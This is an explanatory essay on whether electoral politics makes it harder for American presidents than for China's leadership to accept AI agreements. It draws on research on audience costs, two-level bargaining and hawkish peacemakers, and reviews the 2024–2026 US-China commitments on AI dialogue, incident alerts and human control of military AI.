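# Why elected leaders may find it harder than autocrats to accept AI deals that look weak

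## The argument and the agreements it concerns

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and since 2024 their presidents have made several commitments to each other about AI. An AI agreement is any commitment between governments about AI, from a joint statement to a binding treaty that limits training or military use. An American president depends on voters, a party and often Congress, while Xi Jinping, China's president, heads a ruling party that faces no competitive national election. Political scientists have long asked whether this difference leaves one kind of leader freer to compromise with a rival.

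One answer, applied to AI, runs as follows.

1. A leader who concedes something to a rival loses support at home.
2. Competitive elections make that loss larger.
3. American politics is hawkish on China, so an AI agreement with China is especially costly for a president.
4. The leadership of a one-party state pays less for conceding.
5. That freedom shrinks when the country's elites and citizens lose faith in the rival.

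Conclusion: AI agreements with China will be hard for Washington to accept, and those it does accept may not last.

The concession cost is the domestic political penalty in premise 1. Leaders can face it for giving a rival something, even if they break no promise. It therefore depends largely on what people at home regard as a concession. If two governments promise to warn each other about dangerous accidents, neither gives up much, but if they promise to stop training models above a certain size, the country with the stronger models gives up part of its lead. The same president might find the warning system politically easy to accept and the training limit impossible.

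Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to this problem. An American voter who distrusts China and also fears AI might welcome a limit that binds both countries equally. In that case, an AI agreement could do a president little political harm even if premises 1 and 2 are true.

The conclusion also has two parts, and the five premises support them unequally. Premises 1 to 3 bear directly on whether Washington will accept an agreement, but they show only that accepting one does a president political damage, which a president may think the agreement is worth. The claim that agreements may not last requires either that this damage continue after the signing, so that a challenger can win votes by promising to leave the deal, or that trust later fail on the Chinese side, as premise 5 allows.

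### Hawks, doves and electoral accountability

A hawk is a leader inclined to confront a rival, and a dove is one inclined to compromise. The labels describe a tendency on one issue towards one rival, so a leader can be a hawk on semiconductor exports and a dove on tariffs.

China also has hawks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects specialists' assessments of President Donald Trump's May 2026 visit. One of them, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, described a dispute inside the Chinese government over the H200, an Nvidia AI chip one tier below the best, which Washington had cleared for sale to Chinese firms. China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power, but officials whom Lee called security hawks worried about depending on American technology, and Beijing had slowed earlier purchases. Another contributor, Paul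 Triolo, thought the improvement in relations would stay fragile unless both presidents could restrain hardliners at home. This is compatible with Premise 4, which requires only that accepting a deal that looks weak do less political damage to the Chinese leadership than to an American president. It does contradict a stronger version of the premise, in which the Chinese leadership suffers no damage at all.

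Electoral accountability is the power of voters to reward or remove a leader in competitive elections. Premise 2 depends on it, because a leader who expects to face voters has a reason to avoid what they dislike. It affects Trump indirectly. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars him from winning a third term, so voters who object to a deal can punish only his party's candidates, in congressional races and in the 2028 presidential election. Those candidates therefore have their own reasons to pressure him. Xi faces no competitive elections, although senior party and military figures can still withhold support from him.

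### Negotiating abroad and at home at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of how international and domestic pressures interact. He pictured a leader seated at two tables. At Level I, the leader bargains with foreign counterparts over a provisional text. At Level II, the leader seeks the support of legislators, agencies, interest groups and party colleagues. To succeed at both, an agreement must fall within each country's win-set, meaning all the agreements that the country's domestic politics would accept.

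Putnam used "ratification" for any decision at home on whether to accept an agreement, including a Senate vote or the informal consent of a ministry or an army that would have to carry it out. In this sense, China ratifies agreements even when nobody votes. Those who ratify can usually only accept or refuse, because any amendment reopens the talks abroad.

He also distinguished two ways a government can fail to keep a bargain. In voluntary defection, the leader breaks the agreement because he or she gains from breaking it. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the agreement but cannot win approval for it at home. The argument about Washington mostly concerns involuntary defection, because a president might sincerely want an AI agreement and still be unable to deliver one.

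Putnam's main example, however, shows domestic politics helping a deal succeed. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted until foreign demands strengthened their position. The five premises omit the possibility that an AI agreement could work the same way, with American officials who wanted stricter safety rules using a Chinese commitment to win the argument at home.

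### The forms an agreement can take

American law and practice offer a president four forms of agreement, which differ in who has to consent.

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes |
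| Executive agreement | The president alone, using powers the office already has | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president or other officials, with no vote | No |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in the House and Senate, though ending debate in the Senate can take 60 votes. Congress used this route in 1972 to approve the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The 1963 memorandum that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline was an executive agreement and took effect when the two sides signed it. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 without asking Congress.

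An agreement's subject can limit which legal form it takes. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with legislation from Congress. A binding limit on military AI could well fall under that rule, but a promise to hold talks would not. The form affects how much political harm a leader risks by making concessions, as well as the deal's legal force. A minority of senators can block a treaty, while the president's opponents can respond to a political commitment only through hearings, public criticism and the next election.

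China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes agreements with other governments. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the kinds that must be ratified, including political treaties, boundary and extradition treaties, and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. Many others need only the State Council's approval, and a joint statement needs no ratification. The Communist Party leads foreign policy, so it normally makes the real decision before the legislature considers a text. China has no equivalent of the 34 US senators who can together stop an agreement that the top leader wants.

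### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

So far, the two governments have published only political commitments on AI. None of these limits the training of models or requires either side to give up a weapon. The record is therefore a weak test of the argument. Two American presidents have accepted commitments with China that involve only small concessions, which anyone who believes all five premises would also expect, and neither has submitted an agreement with large concessions to the Senate.

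**Lima, November 2024.** At a summit in Lima on 16 November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Chinese and American officials had held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva that May. The White House readout added that both leaders wanted military AI developed prudently and responsibly. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay that proposes building on the Lima accord, describes it as brief and non-binding. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both militaries remain free to use AI in early warning or in advising commanders, and neither has to show the other how its command system works.

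Biden left office two months later. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached the agenda under the new administration. The talks lapsed without either government having to renounce anything.

Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived US-China talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI." Trump told reporters that they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the American side, went further, describing a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." No protocol text followed, so the only firm commitment was to start the dialogue. By late May,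 Fudan University noted, neither side had fully disclosed the arrangements or agenda for the talks.

The way Bessent presented the talks to Americans suggests that he expected political damage from appearing to make concessions and tried to limit it. He said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead." The Fudan analysis interprets this as a signal that raising the subject was not a sign of weakness. He also named criminals and terrorists as the danger, which moved attention from the rivalry between the two states to a threat that both faced. These remarks are only suggestive evidence, because he may have had Beijing in mind as much as American voters.

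The most concrete commitment began as an American proposal for an AI incident alert system. Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," according to *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (Business Standard, 2026).

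Both governments then published the outcome. The seventh item on China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The White House fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains nearly the same two sentences but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)," Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that both sides had agreed to use that name, yet the Chinese list uses "AI." The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that each government wrote its own version for its own public.

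The September texts commit the two governments to hold a dialogue and create a channel, but do not oblige anyone to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

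Cold War agreements were more specific. The 1963 hotline memorandum specified the circuits and the terminal equipment. In a separate 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. Nothing the United States and China have published on AI contains such a duty.

Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command," according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those areas, as EconoTimes pointed out, so they are best understood as American aims. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced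 a separate date for the November exchange.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he ranked this among the trip's main achievements. His wording changed during the interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. He first spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

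These rules differ. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would let that drone act alone once a person had approved the wider operation. Without an agreed text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which rule the presidents had in mind, or whether they discussed the difference.

The Chinese account is narrower still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents its sentence on AI as an appeal by Xi alone. He said that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The readout does not mention military AI, though it does say that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo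 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

The public evidence suggests that the two governments reached an understanding in Shenzhen, which one describes as an agreement and the other has not confirmed as one. It does not require either military to change any weapon or procedure. Bessent's eagerness to advertise it is still some evidence against premise 3, because an administration that expected to be punished for any AI deal with China would have had reason to keep quiet about this one.

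The administration also took tougher measures around the time of the understanding. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

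## What a concession costs a leader at home, and how that changes the bargaining

Premise 1 is that a leader who concedes something to a rival loses support at home. Much of the research cited to support it measures a different penalty, for making a threat and not acting on it. The two penalties have different causes and affect AI negotiations differently.

### Conceding, backing down and breaking a promise

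If a president agrees to limit the computing power that American labs may use to train a model, and voters disapprove because they think the limit helps China, their disapproval is a concession cost.

Suppose instead that the president publicly threatens to stop all chip exports to China unless Beijing lets inspectors into its data centres. Beijing refuses, and the exports continue. Some voters will dislike the exports, while others will mind that the president made a threat and did nothing. Only the second reaction is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or promise and then not carrying it out.

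A broken promise can also create an audience cost. If the president signed the training limit and later let American laboratories exceed it, even some people who had never liked the limit might object, because they expect presidents to keep their word. Researchers have focused on threats, and *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) notes that theorists generally treat promises separately.

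The prospect of losing public support for making a concession gives a president a reason not to sign. After signing, the prospect of losing support for breaking a promise is a reason to stay in, so it may help an agreement last. The loss of support for backing down makes agreement harder for a president who has taken a firm public position. A president who swore never to restrict American AI and then accepted a limit would lose support for both the limit and the reversal, and a poll taken afterwards would show only the total loss.

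### Why a democracy's threats may be easier to believe

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) made audience costs central to the study of crises. Fearon separated what a leader loses by conceding the disputed issue, which he assumed to be the same whenever the leader concedes, from further losses that build up during the crisis, including audience costs.

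1. Two governments dispute something. Each knows what it would risk to win, but neither knows this about the other, and both have reason to exaggerate.
2. A private assurance of resolve proves little, because a government that is bluffing can give the same assurance.
3. A public threat or a movement of troops exposes the leader to punishment at home for backing down, and the punishment grows as the confrontation continues.
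4. A leader who expects to give way in the end does better to give way early. One who keeps escalating is therefore more likely to be willing to fight, and the opponent can learn from this.
5. The punishment may eventually exceed the expected cost of war. The leader is then locked in, and would rather fight than back down even if the issue did not justify a war at the start.
6. Elections make it easy for citizens to punish a leader. Democratic leaders therefore run up larger audience costs, and opponents have more reason to believe their threats.

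Some notation shows how this argument differs from premise 1. Let *c* be the loss from conceding the issue, *a(t)* the audience cost after the confrontation has lasted for time *t*, and *k* the expected loss from fighting. A leader who gives way at time *t* loses *c + a(t)*, and is locked in once that total exceeds *k*. Only *a(t)* changes during the crisis, and Fearon argued that democracies can make it larger. Premises 1 and 2 are about *c*. They require that conceding is itself a loss for the leader and that competitive elections increase that loss, but Fearon's argument needs neither claim.

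His model gives democracies an advantage, because the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Publicly known military strength has no direct effect once the crisis begins, because both governments took it into account before they entered. This advantage might help a president trying to force China to give something up, but not one who wants to sign a compromise.

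*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) tests two rival accounts of how elections affect a crisis. One is that elections mainly restrain leaders by making war politically risky, so the target of a democracy's threat should doubt it and resist more often. The other is that elections mainly reveal what a government intends, so the target should resist less often. In data on military disputes from 1816 to 1980, Schultz found that targets were less likely to respond with force when the state threatening them was a democracy. The effect was about as large as the difference between being threatened by a minor power and by a major one. He tentatively ruled out the possibility that democracies had simply picked on states that were unlikely to resist.

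This is good evidence that other governments take democratic threats seriously, though audience costs may not be the reason. In Schultz's earlier work, much of the information came from opposition parties, which can expose a government that has little support for war or confirm the resolve of one that has a lot. Neither mechanism implies that voters punish a leader for compromising.

### Experiments on empty threats

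Audience costs are hard to observe in history, because sensible leaders avoid threats that they might have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem with experiments in public opinion surveys. He told American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invader back by force but then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so any difference in the answers came from the empty threat.

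About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. This difference of roughly 16 percentage points is the audience cost. It was larger when the president escalated further before backing down, for example by deploying troops.

The experiment deliberately excludes the penalty leaders face at home for conceding, by having both presidents let the invader win. Disapproval of the president who stayed out is closer to what premise 1 describes, but it doesn't measure that penalty either, because respondents who disliked the outcome had no better one to compare it with.

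Schultz pointed out that bluffing is sometimes the right move, as poker players know, so it is unclear why voters who want the country to do well would punish every bluff that fails. Fearon assumed that voters care about national honour. Alastair Smith, another political scientist, suggested that they see an abandoned threat as a sign of incompetence. When Tomz asked respondents to explain their disapproval, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence, which fits both explanations.

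Later experiments found that consistency matters less than his results suggested. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose 2009 work Snyder and Borghard summarise, found that audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for threatening force. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, because some respondents disliked the threat from the start.

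Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that the political damage from backing down means little unless we also know the damage from going to war instead. They therefore ran two large survey experiments measuring presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. Presidents did well when the other country gave in.

These results suggest that a president can limit the damage from reversing a public position on AI by offering a good reason. A president who had promised never to restrict training could cite a serious accident at an AI laboratory, which would be new information of the kind Levendusky and Horowitz described. Voters might still dislike the terms agreed with China.

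### The evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in post-1945 crises in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They found hardly any, even though they concentrated on cases that should have favored the theory, such as the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Iran hostage crisis.

One reason was that leaders rarely make threats that bind them. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left themselves ways out. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing." The public cannot easily tell whether a leader has broken such a vague threat.

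People at home also cared more about the policy than about whether the leader's actions matched his words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public had punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public was angry about a retreat, it had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898, when French troops reached Fashoda on the upper Nile, Britain published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which appeared to make it harder to back down. But the British public and several ministers were already demanding firmness, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible. Britain's public stand was more a result of those demands than a cause of its firmness.

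These publics also cared about national honour, whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. A leader who lets a rival take something can look weak even without having threatened to stop it. The authoritarian governments facing such threats did not seem to reason about democratic audiences in the way the theory requires. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than domestic pressure.

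Defenders of the theory reply that they would expect audience costs to be rare, since leaders who fear the penalty do not bluff. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that the consequences can then be observed. They also doubt that surveys such as Tomz's resemble politics, because a survey points out the broken threat to respondents and news coverage may not. The historical evidence seems too strong to dismiss as a product of leaders' caution, but it does not show that the penalty found in the experiments is imaginary.

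This critique supports premise 1 more than it weakens it. If people judge the substance of a policy, a president who concedes too much can lose support without ever having made a threat, and Snyder and Borghard say they do not doubt that weak policies can hurt a leader who faces a hawkish public. But the same reasoning makes the premise conditional, since a concession should lose a leader much support only when the public already wants a hard line on the issue.

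### How unequal a compromise voters accept

Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, came closer to measuring how much a concession hurts a leader at home. In the summer of 2012 they surveyed 2,500 American adults about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic, to which neither country had a clear claim. Each respondent read one of 26 versions. In 22 of them the governments settled peacefully, and the United States got between none and all of the territory, in steps of 10 per cent. In the other four they fought, about 1,500 service members died on each side, and one country took all the territory. Respondents then said whether they approved of the president's handling of the dispute.

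Approval was 29 per cent when the United States got nothing, rose to 80 per cent at an even split, and fell to 66 per cent for larger American shares. Among Democrats, 91 per cent approved of an even split, against an average of 73 per cent for larger American shares. Republican approval was also slightly higher for the even split, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Opposition politicians criticised the president in every version, so the even split was popular despite partisan attacks.

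These results support a narrower premise than the one in the argument. Voters punished a president for accepting less than what looked like a fair share, not for compromising as such, since the most popular peaceful outcome gave Russia half the territory.

Voters also distinguished much more sharply between 30 and 50 per cent of the territory than between nothing and 30 per cent, so a president lost a good deal of support for getting somewhat less than half. This can make gambling attractive. A coin toss between nothing and an even split would bring average approval of about 55 per cent, more than a president could expect from accepting a guaranteed quarter of the territory. For the same reason, a president offered a slightly unequal AI agreement might prefer to keep competing and hope for better terms.

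The researchers also varied what the Russian leader said. Some respondents read that he wanted negotiations involving the international community, and others that Russia would enforce its rights on the battlefield if negotiations did not secure them. The aggressive statement lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half, and raised approval after a victorious war by 18 percentage points. Gottfried and Trager explain this with psychological research on fairness, in which people object more strongly to an outcome when they had no say in it. A compromise looks like something the rival has imposed when it follows a threat.

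AI models, unlike the Arctic's resources, are the product of effort, and this difference could matter a great deal because people often judge a fair share by the effort each side has put in. The researchers expected an even split of the Arctic to seem fair because neither country had done anything to create its resources. American companies have spent heavily to build the strongest models, so some voters may regard an identical ceiling for both countries as a loss for the one that is ahead. An experiment about territory cannot establish what AI limit voters would consider fair.

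### A worked example

A leader's win-set is the range of deals acceptable at home. When conceding would hurt the leader politically, that range shrinks and overlaps less with the other side's.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a limit on AI computing power, and each possible deal has a score from 0, where China bears the whole burden, to 100, where the United States does. China will accept any score of 40 or more. The U.S. president, looking only at what the limit would do for the country, would accept any score up to 60. The two sides can agree on anything from 40 to 60, and if they split the difference they settle on 50.

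Now suppose that voters will punish the president for signing any limit with China, and that the president considers this as bad as 15 extra points of burden. The highest score the president can accept falls from 60 to 45, so the range shrinks to 40–45 and its midpoint is 42.5. If the punishment is as bad as 25 points, the president can accept nothing above 35. China still refuses anything below 40, so there is no deal, although both countries would have gained from one.

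The table adds two cases in which the punishment depends on the terms of the deal. A side's gain is the distance between the agreed score and the worst score it would have accepted on the merits. For the president, the gain is that distance minus any punishment.

| Domestic penalty | Scores both sides accept | Midpoint | President's gain | China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
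| 15 points for any deal | 40–45 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 points for any deal | None | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty up to 45, but a ban on anything higher | 40–45 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 points, but only for scores above 50 | 40–50 | 45 | 15 | 5 |

If any deal brings the president a 15-point penalty, the United States gets better terms, carrying a burden of 42.5 instead of 50. But the president's own gain falls from 10 to 2.5, because the penalty applies even on the better terms. The president then has little reason to begin negotiations, even though the United States would do well out of them.

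The last row describes voters like those in the Arctic experiment, who punish a leader only for accepting an unfair share. The 25-point penalty that prevented any deal before no longer affects a deal at 45. The size of the penalty therefore matters less than the share at which voters begin to impose it.

### When tied hands win better terms

A president whose voters dislike concessions may get better terms from a rival. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic explanation, using the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who understands the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

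Schelling thought that governments could do something similar. An American negotiator whose authority is fixed by law can show a foreign counterpart that further concessions are impossible, if Congress will not change the law in time. Negotiators can also use public opinion, by arranging to face charges of appeasement over every small concession so that they become unable to make any.

The buyer in his example never pays the $5,000, because the penalty applies only above $16,000. The fourth row of the table works the same way. A ban on scores above 45 raises the president's gain to 17.5, because voters accept anything below it. If voters instead punish every AI agreement with China, however good its terms, hawks' opposition lets Washington demand better terms but also makes it less interested in getting them.

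American negotiators have used the tactic. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, according to a history that Putnam cites, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Jimmy Carter told Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Constraints can also help America's negotiating partners. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutions that limit what European negotiators may accept.

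Four things can defeat the tactic:

- **The constraint may be too tight.** In the example, a ceiling of 45 gives the United States better terms, while a ceiling of 35 gives it nothing. A president who encourages public anger to strengthen a bargaining position may be unable to calm it afterwards.
- **The other side may not believe it.** Beijing can count votes in the Senate, but it may treat a president's complaints about voters as a negotiating trick, particularly if, as Snyder and Borghard suggest, governments tend to see their opponents as united.
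- **Someone may be able to loosen it.** The seller of the house could find the third person and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. Beijing might likewise wait for the president to win over reluctant senators, and refuse to improve its offer in the meantime.
- **The other side may have tied its own hands.** If officials in Beijing raised China's minimum from 40 to 46, an American ceiling of 45 would rule out every deal.

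*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models negotiations in which both sides face constraints at home. In the model, a highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, as long as the other's constraint is only low or medium. But when the negotiators have incomplete information about each other, the opposite of Schelling's prediction can occur.

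If premise 4 is right and Chinese leaders can accept an unpopular deal more easily than an American president can, their negotiators will find it harder to claim that public opinion forbids a concession. That freedom would make an agreement easier to reach, but it might also leave China with worse terms. Schelling observed that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to use public opinion to bind themselves to a position. He added that a side that has no public opinion to invoke may try to keep the other side's public out of the talks, which would give Beijing a reason to prefer secrecy.

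### When a safety measure looks like a concession

A country may want a computing limit for its own protection, though the example treats the limit as a burden to divide. Whether voters see protection or surrender depends partly on what they expect without an agreement. Putnam argued that the less people fear no agreement, the smaller the win-set becomes. Voters who are content with the present situation will see only the loss, while those who expect unrestricted training to end in disaster will accept a large share of the burden to prevent it.

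In the example above, greater fear of AI would raise the highest score the president could accept on the merits. If that limit rose from 60 to 80, a 25-point penalty for any deal would still leave a ceiling of 55, and the two sides could again agree on anything from 40 to 55. A president would still find a deal hard to defend, because voters can see that a data centre was not built but not that an accident was prevented.

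Division at home can also help a leader reach a deal. Putnam noted that in most arms talks, a negotiator is unlikely to hear complaints that the other side is giving up too many weapons. Domestic pressure then runs in one direction, and hawks can only make a deal harder. Opinion is split on other issues, as it was over the Bonn bargain of 1978, and it could be split on AI safety. Some Americans might reject a weak limit because it does too little about dangerous models, while others might reject a strict one because it slows American companies. A president facing both groups could not satisfy everyone by getting more from China, but would have some domestic support for a limit.

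The way a proposal is made also affects how it is received. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy was willing to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but, as Gottfried and Trager recount, he was not willing to appear to do so under Soviet pressure. The Americans told the Soviets that the deal was off if they mentioned it in public. If the Soviets had refused the secret trade, his administration was ready to make a public one, provided that the Secretary-General of the United Nations proposed it. Both plans involved the same missiles, but the way the trade was made affected whether Kennedy would seem to be giving in.

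A secret trade would be hard to repeat with a limit on AI training, because private companies would have to obey the limit and their investors would notice. A president could still propose the limit first or let a neutral body propose it. Washington proposed the AI incident alert system first, so opponents could not easily describe it as a Chinese demand.

Equal terms may look unequal if voters can see only one side comply. American voters would learn from company announcements and the press that American labs had slowed down. They would have much less evidence about Chinese labs, and those who expected China to cheat would see an equal limit as an American sacrifice. Inspections could reduce that suspicion, but the United States would have to admit inspectors too, which hawks could present as another concession.

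A president can answer such criticism by saying that the United States would want the measure whatever China did. A requirement to test powerful models before release, for example, might be worth having even if no other country adopted it. That defence reduces the political damage at home, but Chinese negotiators can hear it too. If they conclude that Washington will adopt the tests anyway, they have less reason to offer anything in return.

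## Why hawks can sell a deal in a democracy and doves can make one in an autocracy

In February 1972 President Richard Nixon flew to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong, whose government the United States had refused to recognise for more than twenty years. Nixon made a concession on Taiwan, where a rival Chinese government held power. In the communiqué at the end of the visit, the United States acknowledged the position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and said it did not challenge this. Nixon's popularity rose after the trip, and in November he won re-election, carrying 49 of the 50 states.

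Premise 2 is that competitive elections increase the political penalty for making a concession. Nixon's experience suggests that the penalty also depends on which leader concedes. He had made his name as an anti-communist, and Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters accepted from him a policy they would have punished in a politician with a softer record. Hawks have this advantage because voters trust a conciliatory policy more when a hawk proposes it. If the advantage is large, premise 2 applies much more strongly to dovish presidents than to hawkish ones.

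### Why voters trust a reluctant peacemaker

The usual explanation is that most voters lack a president's intelligence reports and expert advisers. They cannot check whether a rival government is ready to keep a bargain, so they judge the bargain partly by who recommends it. A dove likes compromise and might propose one whether or not the moment is right. When a hawk proposes one despite disliking compromise, voters have reason to think that the facts left little choice. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) reviews the research on this idea, including a 1998 article by Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi.

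An example with invented numbers shows how much the proposer's reputation can matter. Suppose voters think there is a 50 per cent chance that a compromise with China would be safe. They believe a hawk would propose 80 per cent of safe compromises and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, while a dove would propose all the safe ones and 70 per cent of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, a proposal from the hawk should raise their estimate that the compromise is safe to 89 per cent, while the same proposal from the dove should raise it only to 59 per cent. But the hawk would also pass up a fifth of the safe compromises, all of which the dove would propose. A country led by hawks would therefore get fewer deals, though each would be easier to approve.

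Voters may also learn about a leader from the decision to negotiate. Kenneth Schultz pointed out that diplomacy moves the head of a hawkish party towards the political centre. This can reassure voters who worried that the leader was a warmonger. When a dove makes the same gesture, it confirms voters' worry that the leader is too soft.

### How large the advantage is

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested both ideas with survey experiments. In April and May 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults to imagine a President Richards in the year 2027. They varied whether respondents read that he was a hawk or a dove and, separately, a Democrat or a Republican, so that they could tell the effect of his reputation from that of his party. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. Half the respondents then read that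 Richards had withdrawn American troops from the region and cancelled military exercises there, while the other half read that he had changed nothing.

Conciliation raised disapproval of both leaders compared with leaving things alone, by 35.4 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, according to the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). The hawk's penalty was therefore about 23 points smaller. Respondents were more confident that the policy served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and more likely to see him as a moderate.

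Respondents next learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost support, the dove much more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the dove still lost support but the hawk gained some. Mattes and Weeks (2018) noted in an earlier account that a hawk receiving a friendly response was the only case in which conciliation made the president more popular.

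These figures are the clearest support so far for premise 2, but they also narrow it, because a dove who reaches out to China appears to face a severe penalty, while a hawk faces a modest one that can become a gain if the effort succeeds. Both penalties are probably larger than an AI agreement would bring, because Richards gave something up before China had offered anything. In the Arctic experiment by Gottfried and Trager, where both countries got part of what they wanted, an even split was the most popular peaceful outcome. A training limit that bound both American and Chinese laboratories would be closer to that split than to a one-sided withdrawal, at least if voters believed that China would comply.

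That belief depends partly on who leads China. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks surveyed another 1,455 people. Good Authority reports that they found more disapproval of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, and that respondents did not trust the other country to keep its side of the bargain.

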